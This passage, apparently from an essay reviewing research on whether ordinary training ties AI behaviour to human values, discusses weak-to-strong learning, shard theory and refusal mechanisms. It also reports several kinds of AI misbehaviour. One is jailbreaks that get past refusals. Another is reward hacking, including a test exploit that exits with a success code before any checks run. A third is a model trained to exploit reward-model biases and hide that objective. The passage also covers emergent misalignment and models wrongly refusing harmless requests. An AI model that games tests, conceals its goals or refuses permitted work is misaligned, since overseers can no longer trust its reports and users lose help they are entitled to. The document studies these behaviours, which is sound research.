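The kind of error also matters. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) studies how quickly error falls as data grows, in models much simpler than language models. If a poorly tuned supervisor's errors come mostly from variance, meaning accidents of its training sample, a student with the right settings can always make its error fall faster than the supervisor's. If they come mostly from bias, meaning a consistent tendency to miss in the same direction, the student can do so only in some cases. Variance and bias roughly correspond to random and systematic errors in human labels.

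*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) adds that a supervisor's accuracy doesn't determine how much a student gains from it, because the student inherits only some of the supervisor's errors. A developer needs clean labels to act on this, and nobody has clean labels for human values. Imitation also has a drawback in practical work on capabilities. According to *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), training a strong model to imitate weaker ones holds it to less capable behavior, so the paper's method transfers only the difference between a stronger and a weaker supervisor.

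Burns and colleagues warned that their setup may make imitation look easier to avoid than it will be with human raters. Their student models had not been pretrained to imitate small models, so a supervisor's mistakes were unfamiliar and probably hard to learn. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they may need very little extra training to predict a person's mistakes. If so, a model trained on human labels would start imitating the raters' mistakes sooner than these experiments suggest.

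## Value-relevant behaviour spread across many heuristics

A model's good behaviour could come from a large collection of heuristics, rather than from its value concept or a single rival to that concept, such as a warm tone. A heuristic is a narrow learned rule that produces good behaviour in one type of situation without using the value concept. One might lead the model to suggest cutting any joke about a former partner from a wedding speech, and another to recommend a vet whenever someone describes a sick dog. Each earns good grades where it applies. A model with enough of them could seem to care about people in almost every conversation its developers tested.

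### How local rules earn reward

In the simplified model of gradient descent, a feature gains weight only from cases in which it is active. A rule for wedding speeches gains weight from cases about wedding speeches, and a rule for veterinary advice gains weight from cases about sick dogs. The update adds up these changes without comparing the two rules or replacing them with a general one. A penalty on large weights pushes slightly towards merging the rules, because one shared weight incurs a smaller penalty than a hundred separate ones.

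Training does favour general features in one respect, because they are active in more cases. Suppose a hundred heuristics each cover one case in a hundred, the value concept is active in every case, and all of them always point to the right answer. If every weight starts at zero and the network represents every feature equally strongly, the concept gains weight a hundred times as fast as any one heuristic and ends up contributing about 99% of the score. The network would have to represent a heuristic ten times as strongly as the concept for the two to contribute equally in the cases the heuristic covers.

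So heuristics need some other advantage, most likely a head start. When reward training begins, a model already has many habits of polite and sensible writing, and these may earn most of the reward.

Suppose they predict the correct label in 95% of cases, and the model gives their recommendation a probability of 95%. The value concept would predict the label every time but has no influence yet. As in the earlier two-feature example, the pull on the concept is the average probability that the model gives to the wrong answer. This is 0.05 when the heuristics are right and 0.95 when they are wrong:

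0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095

Without any heuristics, the pull would have been 0.5. If the heuristics are right with probability a, the pull is 2a(1 − a), which is about 0.02 when a is 99%. This is gradient starvation caused by many small features instead of one large one.

The pull never reaches zero while the heuristics still make mistakes. If the labels are clean and new cases keep arriving, the concept eventually takes over. The table shows how long this takes if we treat the heuristics as one feature that the network represents as strongly as the concept. We again measure training as step size times number of steps.

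| Accuracy of the heuristics | Initial pull on the concept | Training before the concept decides discordant cases |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.18 | 15 |
| 95% | 0.095 | 39 |
| 99% | 0.020 | 280 |
| 99.9% | 0.002 | 4,000 |

The model's motivation will therefore attach to its concept of human values only if training keeps including correctly labelled situations where the heuristics fail, and the concept is active when the model chooses.

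Several things could prevent this. The model could memorise the failures, or training could stop too soon. If raters make the same mistakes as the heuristics, the pull would reverse in the cases that matter most. The model could also learn another heuristic for each type of failure. If these raise accuracy from 95% to 99%, the pull on the concept falls by about four-fifths. Developers who respond to each complaint by training on examples of it may be teaching the model such heuristics.

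Reward training slows the takeover, as it did in the two-feature example. When the heuristics are right 95% of the time, it halves the initial pull, and the concept needs about 250 units of training instead of 39. The pull weakens further if the model becomes more confident in its heuristics without becoming more accurate, falling to about 0.01 at 99% confidence and 95% accuracy.

### Shard theory

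Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed the best-known account of motivation as a collection of local pieces. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was then a researcher, summarised it in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). According to the summary, the theory started from neuroscience and was about people. It holds that human values are influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. Pope and Turner call these influences shards and argue that reinforcement creates them.

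For example, when a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system activates, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Over many such events, the person acquires a friendship shard, which influences decisions involving friends. AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI alignment research, described shard theory in an interview with Pope as a perspective that focuses on what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common.

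A shard can be more sophisticated than a heuristic. A child's juice shard makes the child favour any plan they expect to lead to juice, not just grabbing a visible carton, so it draws on what the child knows about the world. An AI's shard could similarly make the model's choices depend on the value concept in some contexts but not others, for instance when it gives personal advice but not when it writes code. Such a shard would be more than a set of heuristics but less than a link, which has to hold across situations.

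Shard theory also describes how shards might combine. A person can carry out only one plan at a time, so shards that favour different plans have to compromise, which Pope and Turner describe as a kind of bidding. As the person plans further ahead and reflects on conflicts between shards, the compromises could settle into more coherent values.

Suppose a model has one shard for encouragement and another for candour. A week before a wedding, encouragement has a strength of 1 and candour 2, so the model suggests a cut to the best man's speech. On the morning of the wedding, encouragement has a strength of 3 and candour is still at 2, so the model praises the speech. This change is reasonable if encouragement grew stronger because the best man no longer has time to rewrite the speech, but not if the word "morning" happened to trigger the shard. Coherent values would require the strengths to change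 only for reasons that matter.

This gives alignment by default a second route, in which reward training produces many partial attachments to human values and later planning joins them together. But a shard for approval would also influence the plans, and the theory doesn't guarantee that the shards people would want to have the most influence are the strongest. The comparison with people is also uncertain, because people learn among others of roughly equal ability, who often notice deception and punish it, whereas an AI could eventually outwit its raters. A defender can reply that the result depends on which behaviour gets reinforced, however powerful the people reinforcing it are. If so, it depends on the quality of the labels. Pope and Turner also stated the theory in words rather than equations, so it makes few precise predictions about what researchers should find inside a network.

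### Arithmetic by many rules

Arithmetic provides some of the clearest evidence that language models can produce good answers by combining narrow rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To find which parts of the network produced the answer, they replaced each part's activations with those from a different problem and measured how much the answer's probability changed. In Llama3-8B, the parts they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough to do the arithmetic.

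Most of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One became active on subtractions whose answer lay between 150 and 180 and made all the numbers in that range more likely. Others responded to features such as an even first number. No single neuron has to pick out 158, because many neurons each make it slightly more likely. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern.

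The experimenters then switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on sums that fitted the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other sums. The remaining accuracy came partly from other heuristics that applied to the same sums. We would expect this from a collection of local rules, because a general method would not fail mainly on sums with, for example, an even first number.

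The heuristics also appeared early. Pythia-6.9B has public checkpoints from throughout its training, and the first one that was good at arithmetic, at step 23,000 of 143,000, already relied on heuristics. At every checkpoint the experimenters tested, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. They found no earlier general method that the heuristics had replaced, and no such method had taken over by the end of training.

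Ordinary training produced a patchwork of heuristics for subtraction, even though subtraction has a short general procedure and its answers aren't a matter of opinion. This supports the claim that no step in gradient descent merges local rules. However, the models would have had to build the general procedure, whereas a concept of human values would already be available. Nikankin and colleagues also note that their models process several digits as one unit, which makes the methods children learn at school harder to apply. They chose the categories of heuristic themselves, so they may have missed patterns that people don't easily recognise.

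### How preference training reduced toxicity

Models learn arithmetic mostly in pretraining. To see what preference training changes, in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied the internals of GPT2-medium, a small and now very old model. They trained it with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the preferred reply in each pair and lowers that of the other. On prompts chosen to provoke abuse, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

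The training barely changed the weights that promote insults and swearing. Small shifts throughout the network made the model activate these weights less often. Lee and colleagues concluded that the training had bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text without removing it.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, showed in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) that this explanation was incomplete. In four models, they gave only the toxic neurons their post-training activations, which produced between 2.5% and 24% of the full reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons of the same type. Slightly more than half of them moved the output away from toxicity and the others moved it towards toxicity, so the improvement was the net effect of opposing changes.

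A single concept can act through many neurons, so behaviour spread over many neurons is not necessarily spread over many heuristics. Yang and colleagues found that, among the neurons that reduced toxicity, each one's shift depended on its alignment with a single direction that represents toxicity. They reduced toxicity further than the training had by editing activations according to the same alignment. Thousands of small changes can therefore amount to a change in how a model uses one concept. The arithmetic results are better evidence for heuristics because there each group of neurons mattered mainly for its own kind of sum.

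### Recognising harm and refusing to help

Refusing harmful requests is closer to acting on human values than avoiding swear words is. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined activations in three chat models at two points in the prompt. Activations at the end of the user's request mainly reflected whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the whole prompt, just before the reply, mainly reflected whether the model would refuse. When a model wrongly refused a harmless request, its activations at the earlier point usually still indicated that the request was harmless.

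To separate the two directions' causal effects, the experimenters asked the model whether harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The refusal direction therefore seems to control refusal without changing the model's assessment of the request.

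The concept of harmfulness has some influence on refusals. Shifting Llama3's internal representations of harmless requests in the direction that encodes harmfulness made it refuse up to 94% of them, although the effect was much weaker in the other two models. But further training can stop behaviour from depending on a concept while leaving the concept intact. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests, its internal signal of harmfulness hardly changed.

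Work from 2026 mostly supports this separation. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that harmfulness is already readable in models that have only been pretrained, and that later training mainly strengthens refusal rather than the recognition of harm. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe halfway through processing a prompt ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about 95% of the time, but changes to later computation could still reverse whether the answer was safe. *HARC* (2026) describes harmfulness and refusal directions that diverge in certain layers, and proposes coupling them. If that works, it will show that developers can link the two deliberately, but not that ordinary training does so.

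In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied what refusals depend on. The study used stories and moral judgements to find a small set of directions that represent moral content in OLMo-3, an open model with public checkpoints. These directions formed during pretraining, and by the end of it they almost exactly matched their final pretrained form (a cosine similarity of 0.999, where 1 means identical). Later training rotated them once, by about 40 degrees, after which they stayed the same. The direction that controls refusals had a similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest equivalent in the pretrained model, so later training had built it largely from scratch.

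To test causation, the study swapped progressively larger parts of the model's moral representation between the two requests in each of 42 matched pairs. Larger swaps changed the model's moral judgements more. Once the swap included a single direction for harm, swapping more had no further effect on the model's refusals. About three-quarters of what drove the refusals lay outside the moral representation.

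In this model, safety training attached refusals to a narrow signal of harm even though a much broader moral representation was available, which is close to what the heuristic account predicts. But the result comes from one author and one model with seven billion parameters, and in a less thorough check, Llama's refusals did respond to broad moral content. A narrow signal may also be appropriate. A request for help with breaking a promise raises a moral question, but few people would want a chatbot to refuse it for that reason.

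### The argument from failed refusals

Developers have spent years training models to refuse dangerous requests, but people still find prompts that make the models comply. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a post from February 2026, treats this as a test of alignment by default. It considers only clear cases, such as requests for help with making nerve agents. A model trained on the internet can tell that people would disapprove of helping. Raters don't approve such replies, so bad labels can't explain the failures. Companies also have strong commercial and legal reasons to prevent them.

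The post argues that if ordinary training attached behaviour to any human value, it should have done so for the rule "don't help users do things that will foreseeably cause serious harm". The rule is simple, common in the training data and heavily reinforced. Yet models break it when a prompt differs superficially from those in their safety training. The post concludes that they learned narrow proxies that produce refusals on familiar prompts.

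*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025), which the post's author cites as theoretical support, divides the gap between a trained model and the best possible one into three errors: the network can't represent the best rule exactly, it learns from a limited sample, and training stops before it finds the best fit. In practice none of these errors is zero, so a model never fully satisfies its training objective. The limited sample also leaves room for shortcuts that fail elsewhere, like the reliance on backgrounds in the waterbird images. The argument establishes that there will be a gap, but not how large it will be or whether it will affect the rule against serious harm or something trivial.

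One commenter replied to the post that the model was deceived. Some prompts tell a false story in which helping would be harmless or even kind. A model that believes the story is gullible, but its decision would have been right if the story were true. The commenter took such failures as evidence that models have learned a moral system, since a moral reason could hardly persuade a model that didn't respond to moral reasons. Another commenter objected that many prompts succeed without making the model believe anything false. Neither had figures on how common each kind of prompt is.

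Zhao and colleagues found some support for each side. When a prompt relied on persuasion, the model's internal harmfulness signal sometimes marked the request as harmless, which fits the reply that the model was deceived. In some other failures, the refusal signal fell while the harmfulness signal stayed high, so deception about the harm can't explain them.

Another reply is that a different character was answering. A language model can simulate many characters, and safety training mainly shapes one of them, the helpful assistant. If a prompt makes the model speak as someone else, the assistant may still have good values. The commenter who argued this compared asking whether the whole model is aligned to asking whether humanity is left-handed. The post's author answered that safety depends on the whole system. Alignment by default would require ordinary training both to produce a well-motivated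 character and to make it dominant. The author considered the failures strong evidence against the assistant being dominant and weaker evidence against it having good values. The commenter largely agreed about dominance.

This reply explains the failures, but if a change of character is enough to stop the model acting on its concept of human values, then its choices don't depend on that concept in every situation.

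The failures probably make behaviour seem to conflict with values more often than it does in ordinary use, because people search for prompts that cause failures. Someone with unlimited attempts could also trick many people into helping a poisoner, even though they would never do so knowingly. So the failures are good evidence that safety training hasn't made models follow a general rule against serious harm in all circumstances, but weaker evidence about what guides them in the conversations most users have.

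### Coherent preferences

If many heuristics had combined into unified values, a model's preferences should be coherent. A model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C, and rewording the question shouldn't change its answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and tested whether one set of numerical scores for the outcomes could explain the choices. The scores explained larger models' choices better. They took this as evidence that value systems emerge as models grow, and they found some values that most people would reject.

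This is evidence against the idea that large models are just bundles of unrelated reactions, because heuristics that each responded to the wording of one kind of question would probably produce many contradictions. It also fits the suggestion in shard theory that local influences can combine.

However, the commenter who distinguished between the assistant and other characters would expect a language model to have a separate, coherent preference ordering for each character it can simulate, but not to be coherent as a whole. On this view, a study that questions only the assistant would find one ordering and miss the rest. Reblitz-Richardson reports a related instability in GPT-OSS, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. That reasoning could change whether the model refused.

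Forced choices can also make indifference look like a preference. And they measure what a model says it would choose, which may not match what it does, as with the best man's speech.

Coherent answers also do not require a unified mechanism. The correct answers given by the models in the arithmetic study are consistent with one another, yet they come from hundreds of overlapping heuristics. Similarly, a model could give consistent answers about human welfare because its heuristics cover the questions well, and then behave unpredictably in a situation that none of them covers. Even if its preferences are unified, they may be unified around something other than what people value.

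## When fine-tuning does attach behaviour to a broad concept, and whether it lasts

Several experiments since 2025 have found that training models on a single kind of bad behaviour changed how they behaved in general. This suggests that fine-tuning can attach behaviour to a broad concept rather than only teaching narrow heuristics. For alignment by default, it also matters which concept the behaviour attaches to and whether the attachment survives later training.

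Training can fail to link a model's choices to its value concept in several ways. The choices may depend on no broad concept, as with a collection of heuristics. They may depend on a different concept, such as what raters will approve of. Or they may depend on the value concept until further training removes that dependence. A temporary dependence like this doesn't count as a link by the definition used here, but it deserves its own category because a developer who had created one could try to protect it.

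### Emergent misalignment

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes. The models learned to do this, but they also began to give toxic and harmful replies to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. It was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

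In one control, models trained on secure code didn't change in this way, so training on code alone was not the cause. In another, models trained on insecure code with a stated educational purpose, such as showing students what a security hole looks like, didn't change either. If the models had only learned a rule about code, the purpose should have made no difference. The second result is therefore good evidence that the training acted on something like a concept of harmful intent.

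Other narrow datasets have similar effects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three models, each fine-tuned on narrow data about medicine, finance or sports. Each model then answered 168 prompts from outside its training domain, eight times per prompt. The medical model gave misaligned replies 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%. Those rates are high for behaviour that nobody trained directly, but the models still gave acceptable replies about two-thirds of the time or more, so the concept didn't determine every reply.

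The size of the effect varies widely. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the insecure-code experiment on Olmo-32B, an open model, and saw misalignment rise by only about 4% across their tests. It hardly rose on the general questions that Betley and colleagues had used. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, and that there was only limited evidence of a stable internal signature. So some of the broad changes may be shallower than they look.

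### The general and the narrow solution

A model trained on harmful medical advice could fit the examples by becoming harmful in general or only about medicine. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues compared these solutions in *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*. They first fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned replies to about 40% of general ones.

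Researchers had trouble producing a model that gave bad medical advice but was otherwise normal. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't work. The model became generally misaligned even when only a sixth of the examples were bad, and with a smaller share it learned neither the general misalignment nor the bad medical advice well. With one bad example to every twelve good ones, the general misalignment disappeared, but the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

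Penalising change in other fields worked. During training, the experimenters also measured the KL divergence between the new model and the original on examples from those fields, which is how far the new model's predicted probabilities had moved from the old ones. With a strong enough penalty on this divergence, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but no misaligned replies to the general test questions.

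They made general and narrow versions in three ways: by adding a single vector to the activations in a middle layer, by training a small adapter, and by training a larger one. An adapter is a set of extra weights trained while the rest of the model stays fixed. They then compared the versions for efficiency and stability.

Efficiency here means achieving a low loss with a small change to the model. The experimenters scaled each set of learned weights up and down and recorded the loss on the medical training data at each size. The narrow solution usually needed a larger change to reach its lowest loss, which was still higher than the general solution's.

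To test stability, they mixed noise into the learned weights:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y

Here x is the learned weights, y is noise at right angles to them, and ε sets the amount of noise. At ε = 0.6, for example, the noisy weights are 0.8x + 0.6y. In all three set-ups, the loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one at any given noise level.

Models that had learned the narrow solution reverted to the general one when training on the medical examples continued without the penalty. Ordinary training therefore moved them away from the narrow solution even though they had already reached it.

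Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule on one narrow task to look for a solution that fitted the data equally well and did less damage elsewhere. They found no strong run that combined better general alignment with a similar or lower training loss. They also found that a model's activations on the test questions before the narrow training could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Activations from the pretrained model could predict this too, so pretraining seems to have helped determine where the effects of the narrow training would spread.

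### Why the general solution fits better

It is clear why a general solution might be simpler, but less clear why it should fit narrow data better, as a commenter under the post pointed out. The research team replied that the narrow solution needs a condition, roughly "if the question is medical, be harmful", and that this condition may sometimes fail to trigger.

A few failures can raise the average loss sharply because the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the training answer. Suppose the general solution always gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.8, for a loss of 0.22. The narrow solution gives it 0.9 in 95% of cases, but its condition misfires in the other 5%, where the probability is only 0.01. Its average probability is higher, at about 0.86, but its average loss is also higher, at 0.33. With these numbers, the narrow solution has the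 higher loss if its condition misfires in more than about 2.6% of cases.

The commenter doubted this, since language models are very good at recognising medical questions and could treat a question as medical when in doubt. Another commenter pointed out that GPT-4o had written the bad advice in response to a short instruction to be subtly misaligned, and suggested that taking on a personality that fits that instruction may be easier than learning a rule about when to apply it. The team said it did not yet know why the general solution was more stable.

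Part of the answer is that the training data had none of the discordant cases described earlier. Every example was medical, so "be harmful" and "be harmful about medicine" always led to the same behaviour. Learning the extra condition would have taken more training without improving the model's results on those examples. The penalty on change in other fields supplied the missing discordant cases, and when the experimenters removed it, nothing in training maintained the condition. This explains why training didn't favour the narrow solution, but not why the general one had a lower loss.

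### Which concept training selects

These results give alignment by default its best empirical support. They suggest that using a concept from pretraining can be the way to fit a narrow set of examples with the least change to the model. The models that learned arithmetic had no existing general procedure to use. If a model already has a concept of acting well, training it on good behaviour in a few areas might likewise make it act well in general, because that would take less change than learning a separate rule for each area.

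But the concept that is easiest to learn may not be the intended one. The medical examples contained nothing about general misconduct, yet the model learned it anyway. If training can replace a narrow target with a broad concept that is easier to learn, it could also replace human values with "say what a pleasant assistant would say", provided that this fits the examples and is easier to learn than human values.

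Bad behaviour is probably also easier to attach to a broad concept than good behaviour. Few ordinary motives would lead someone to give subtly dangerous medical advice, so a model trained to give it has few alternatives to a concept of harmfulness to learn. Good advice fits many motives, including concern for the patient, a wish for approval and a habit of sounding professional. To show which of these a model had learned from training on good behaviour, an experiment would need cases where the motives lead to different advice.

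A less hopeful reading of emergent misalignment appears in the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, which says that narrow fine-tuning "erodes safety alignment". On this reading, the models lost some of the good behaviour that earlier training had given them, rather than attaching their behaviour to a concept of harm. The educational control counts against erosion as the whole explanation, because fine-tuning on insecure code with an innocent purpose should have eroded the earlier training too. Both readings may be partly right.

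### Extending behaviour to biases a model had only read about

Marks and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave a model a broad hidden objective. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes each step of repeating the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B.

The experimenters first trained the model on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate does not belong in the dish. They then trained it with direct preference optimization on pairs of replies in which the preferred reply exploited more of the biases. They kept five biases out of this stage and tried to remove every example to which those five applied.

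Afterwards, the model exploited the trained biases more often, and it also exploited the five that appeared only in the documents. A habit of adding chocolate to recipes would not produce the other behaviours, so the training seems to have strengthened something the biases had in common. Consistent with this, the same internal feature was active when the model exploited various biases and when it read the documents about them.

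The training method made a large difference. When the experimenters instead trained the model to imitate the high-scoring replies, it exploited the trained biases more than it had before this stage, but the held-out ones less. They suspect that their filter missed some examples in which a held-out bias applied and the reply ignored it. Imitating those replies would teach the model to ignore the bias too. Preference training would be less affected, because it uses only the difference between two replies, and in most pairs neither reply exploited the held-out bias. The imitation-trained model's behaviour didn't extend beyond the cases it had practised, which is the result to expect when training doesn't link behaviour to a broad concept.

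Even in the successful version, it is uncertain which concept the behaviour depended on. The model may have learned to do whatever reward models prefer, or to do the odd things described in those documents. To test this, the experimenters showed the model news articles, one of which revealed a new preference. They checked whether the model acted on that preference more often when the article attributed it to a reward model than when it attributed it to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. For Llama, the difference was small and within the margin of error. For the Haiku model from the original experiment, the difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. Pleasing reward models is therefore a better explanation for Haiku's behaviour than for Llama's.

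If the explanation is right, the model's choices became linked to its concept of the grader rather than to its concept of human values, as Wentworth expected. Further training didn't remove this link. When the experimenters trained the model to resist questions about its objective, it almost never confessed in their automated tests but exploited the biases as often as before.

The set-up also differs greatly from ordinary training. The experimenters obtained the high-scoring replies by telling the model to maximise its reward-model score and writing the start of its reasoning, which contained a plan to exploit the biases. The experiment shows that training can create a link to the grading process when people arrange for it, but not how often this happens unprompted.

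### Teaching a disposition before fine-tuning

Developers could try to create a better link by teaching a model about good behaviour before they reward it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and varied only what the training text contained about AI. For one model, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. Another model got documents in which the AI acts badly, a third got text with most discussion of AI filtered out, and a fourth got ordinary text.

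The test questions described a situation and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. One asked the model to design its successor and choose whether to make it follow the official specification or be secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first group of questions but not like those in the second. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before fine-tuning.

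| Training text | Questions with related documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good documents helped about as much on questions they didn't cover as on those they did, which memorised answers wouldn't explain. The bad documents had a modest effect, and only on questions they covered. The comparison between ordinary and filtered text is the most relevant to alignment by default, because no one designed the ordinary text to teach anything about AI. Training on ordinary text made the misaligned choice more common than training on filtered text did, by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other.

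These models were learning how AI assistants behave, which is a different concept from what people value. A model could choose the aligned action because AI systems in its training text usually do. This link is fairly benign, since it led to good choices in the tests, but it might give little guidance in situations the documents had not prepared the model for. The tests also offered only two choices, and a model that picks the right one may not carry it out in a long task with real tools. Tice and colleagues also found that the good documents did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

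In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to teach Llama 3.1 8B concern for animals by training it on a few thousand synthetic documents. The documents associated this concern with good results, and sometimes with AI assistants, but didn't instruct the model to care about animals. A separate language model judged Llama's answers to 26 questions about situations such as farming and research, including some about fictional species.

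The model also showed more compassion towards people than one trained on documents about urban density, even though its training documents never mentioned people. Documents that said AI assistants are naturally compassionate worked better than documents about animal welfare that didn't mention AI. Both findings suggest that the training strengthened a general concept of compassion, and that linking this concept to the model's idea of an assistant helped it influence the model's answers.

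### Reward hacking and wider misconduct

In the experiments described so far, people wrote or selected the bad examples. A model can also discover bad behaviour for itself through reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that models that learned reward hacking in the company's own coding environments also behaved in misaligned ways on unrelated tests.

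If this is typical, a flawed grader can attach a model's behaviour to a broad concept of misconduct, as well as teaching it to exploit one flaw. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether the result holds outside Anthropic. They gave four open models, with between 7 billion and 120 billion parameters, programming problems whose tests had three known flaws. One exploit made the program exit with a success code before the tests had checked anything.

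In one version, the prompt described the flaws and asked the model not to use them. In another, the experimenters first trained the model on roughly 70,000 synthetic documents describing the flaws, and the prompt didn't mention the flaws. As a control, they ran the same training with the exploits disabled.

The models often learned to hack, but the wider misconduct was inconsistent. In the version with documents, both Olmo models learned to hack and both GPT-OSS models failed to. The Olmo runs had average misalignment scores between 5.7% and 12.8%. Much of this came from a single test of whether the model would frame a colleague, where 15% to 65% of replies were misaligned. On the general questions from the insecure-code experiment, the rate never exceeded 3.5%.

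The controls weaken the result further. The smaller Olmo model became slightly more misaligned even with the exploits disabled. The documents alone raised the misalignment scores of two of the four models before any reward training, so hacking can't explain the whole increase. In a version that combined documents and prompts, the largest model learned to hack but became less misaligned.

Golechha and colleagues suggest several reasons why their result differs from Anthropic's, but have not yet tested them. A model may be able to memorise three exploits without forming a general intention to cheat, while a greater variety might force it to learn something broader. Open models may also associate reward hacking less strongly with wrongdoing, or have a weaker sense that the assistant that cheats is the same one that answers other questions.

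Anthropic's result is an example of a link to another concept. In many of the open-model runs, the models learned to hack but otherwise changed little, which looks more like what happens without such a link. If a model can learn three exploits without becoming generally dishonest, it may also learn to be honest in three kinds of task without becoming generally honest.

### Whether the attachment lasts

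Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four of their models in the same way, with 2.15 million sample conversations followed by preference training on 270,000 pairs. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The effect of the documents about well-behaved AI therefore lasted, although fine-tuning slightly raised that model's misalignment. The effect of documents about badly behaved AI did not last, and after fine-tuning the model trained on them was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text.

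Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that their effect was much less durable. They compared the document-trained model with one trained on questions and compassionate answers about animals, then trained both on ordinary conversations unrelated to animals.

| Unrelated training samples | Score after documents | Score after questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
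| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

An advantage of 36 points shrank to 6 and then to almost nothing. This is the clearest example here of later training removing a dependence, because the advantage disappeared without any training against compassion. In the simplified model of gradient descent, data unrelated to a feature should on average leave its weight unchanged, so either that model omits something important or the ordinary conversations were more related to compassion than they seemed.

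Part of the document-trained model's advantage disappeared because the other model improved, which the experimenters think may be related to the format of the data. The document-trained model had also learned from about 27 times as much relevant text, so its early lead doesn't show that documents teach values better than conversations do. Nobody has checked whether the AI judge's scores match those of human experts.

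Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their results differ from those of Tice and colleagues because they added the documents to a model that had already learned to follow instructions, whereas Tice and colleagues added them earlier. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also used less relevant text, about 5 million tokens (words or fragments of words) compared with at least 500 million. Tice and colleagues still got most of the benefit when they added the documents only in the last 1% of the training before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model then chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents had been included throughout.

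Ordinary training can also weaken safer behaviour taught during fine-tuning. Yong and Bach (2026) found in *Self-Jailbreaking* that harmless training on maths and code made models refuse fewer harmful requests, even though they could still recognise the harm.

### The pull of pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a general explanation for such losses. It treats a language model as a compressor of all its training data. A compressor with limited capacity does best by fitting the largest dataset closely, at the expense of smaller ones. The pretraining dataset is much larger than the alignment dataset, so further training on a little new data should worsen the model's fit to the alignment data more than its fit to the pretraining data.

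They compare this to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches a weak spring further than a stiff one. For each dataset i,

F ∝ |D_i| · ΔD_i

where F is the force, |D_i| is the size of the dataset and ΔD_i is how far the model's behaviour moves away from it. If pretraining used 1,000 times as much data as alignment training, the same disturbance would move the model 1,000 times as far from its alignment data as from its pretraining data. The proof assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data and treats the model as if it had learned from all the datasets together, whereas developers train on them in sequence.

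In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three versions of a model at successive points in fine-tuning. They then trained earlier versions on later ones' answers, and vice versa. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers produced a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, though the difference was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). This fits the idea that models resist leaving their pretrained behaviour. However, the two losses were measured on different texts, and the later answers may have been harder to predict.

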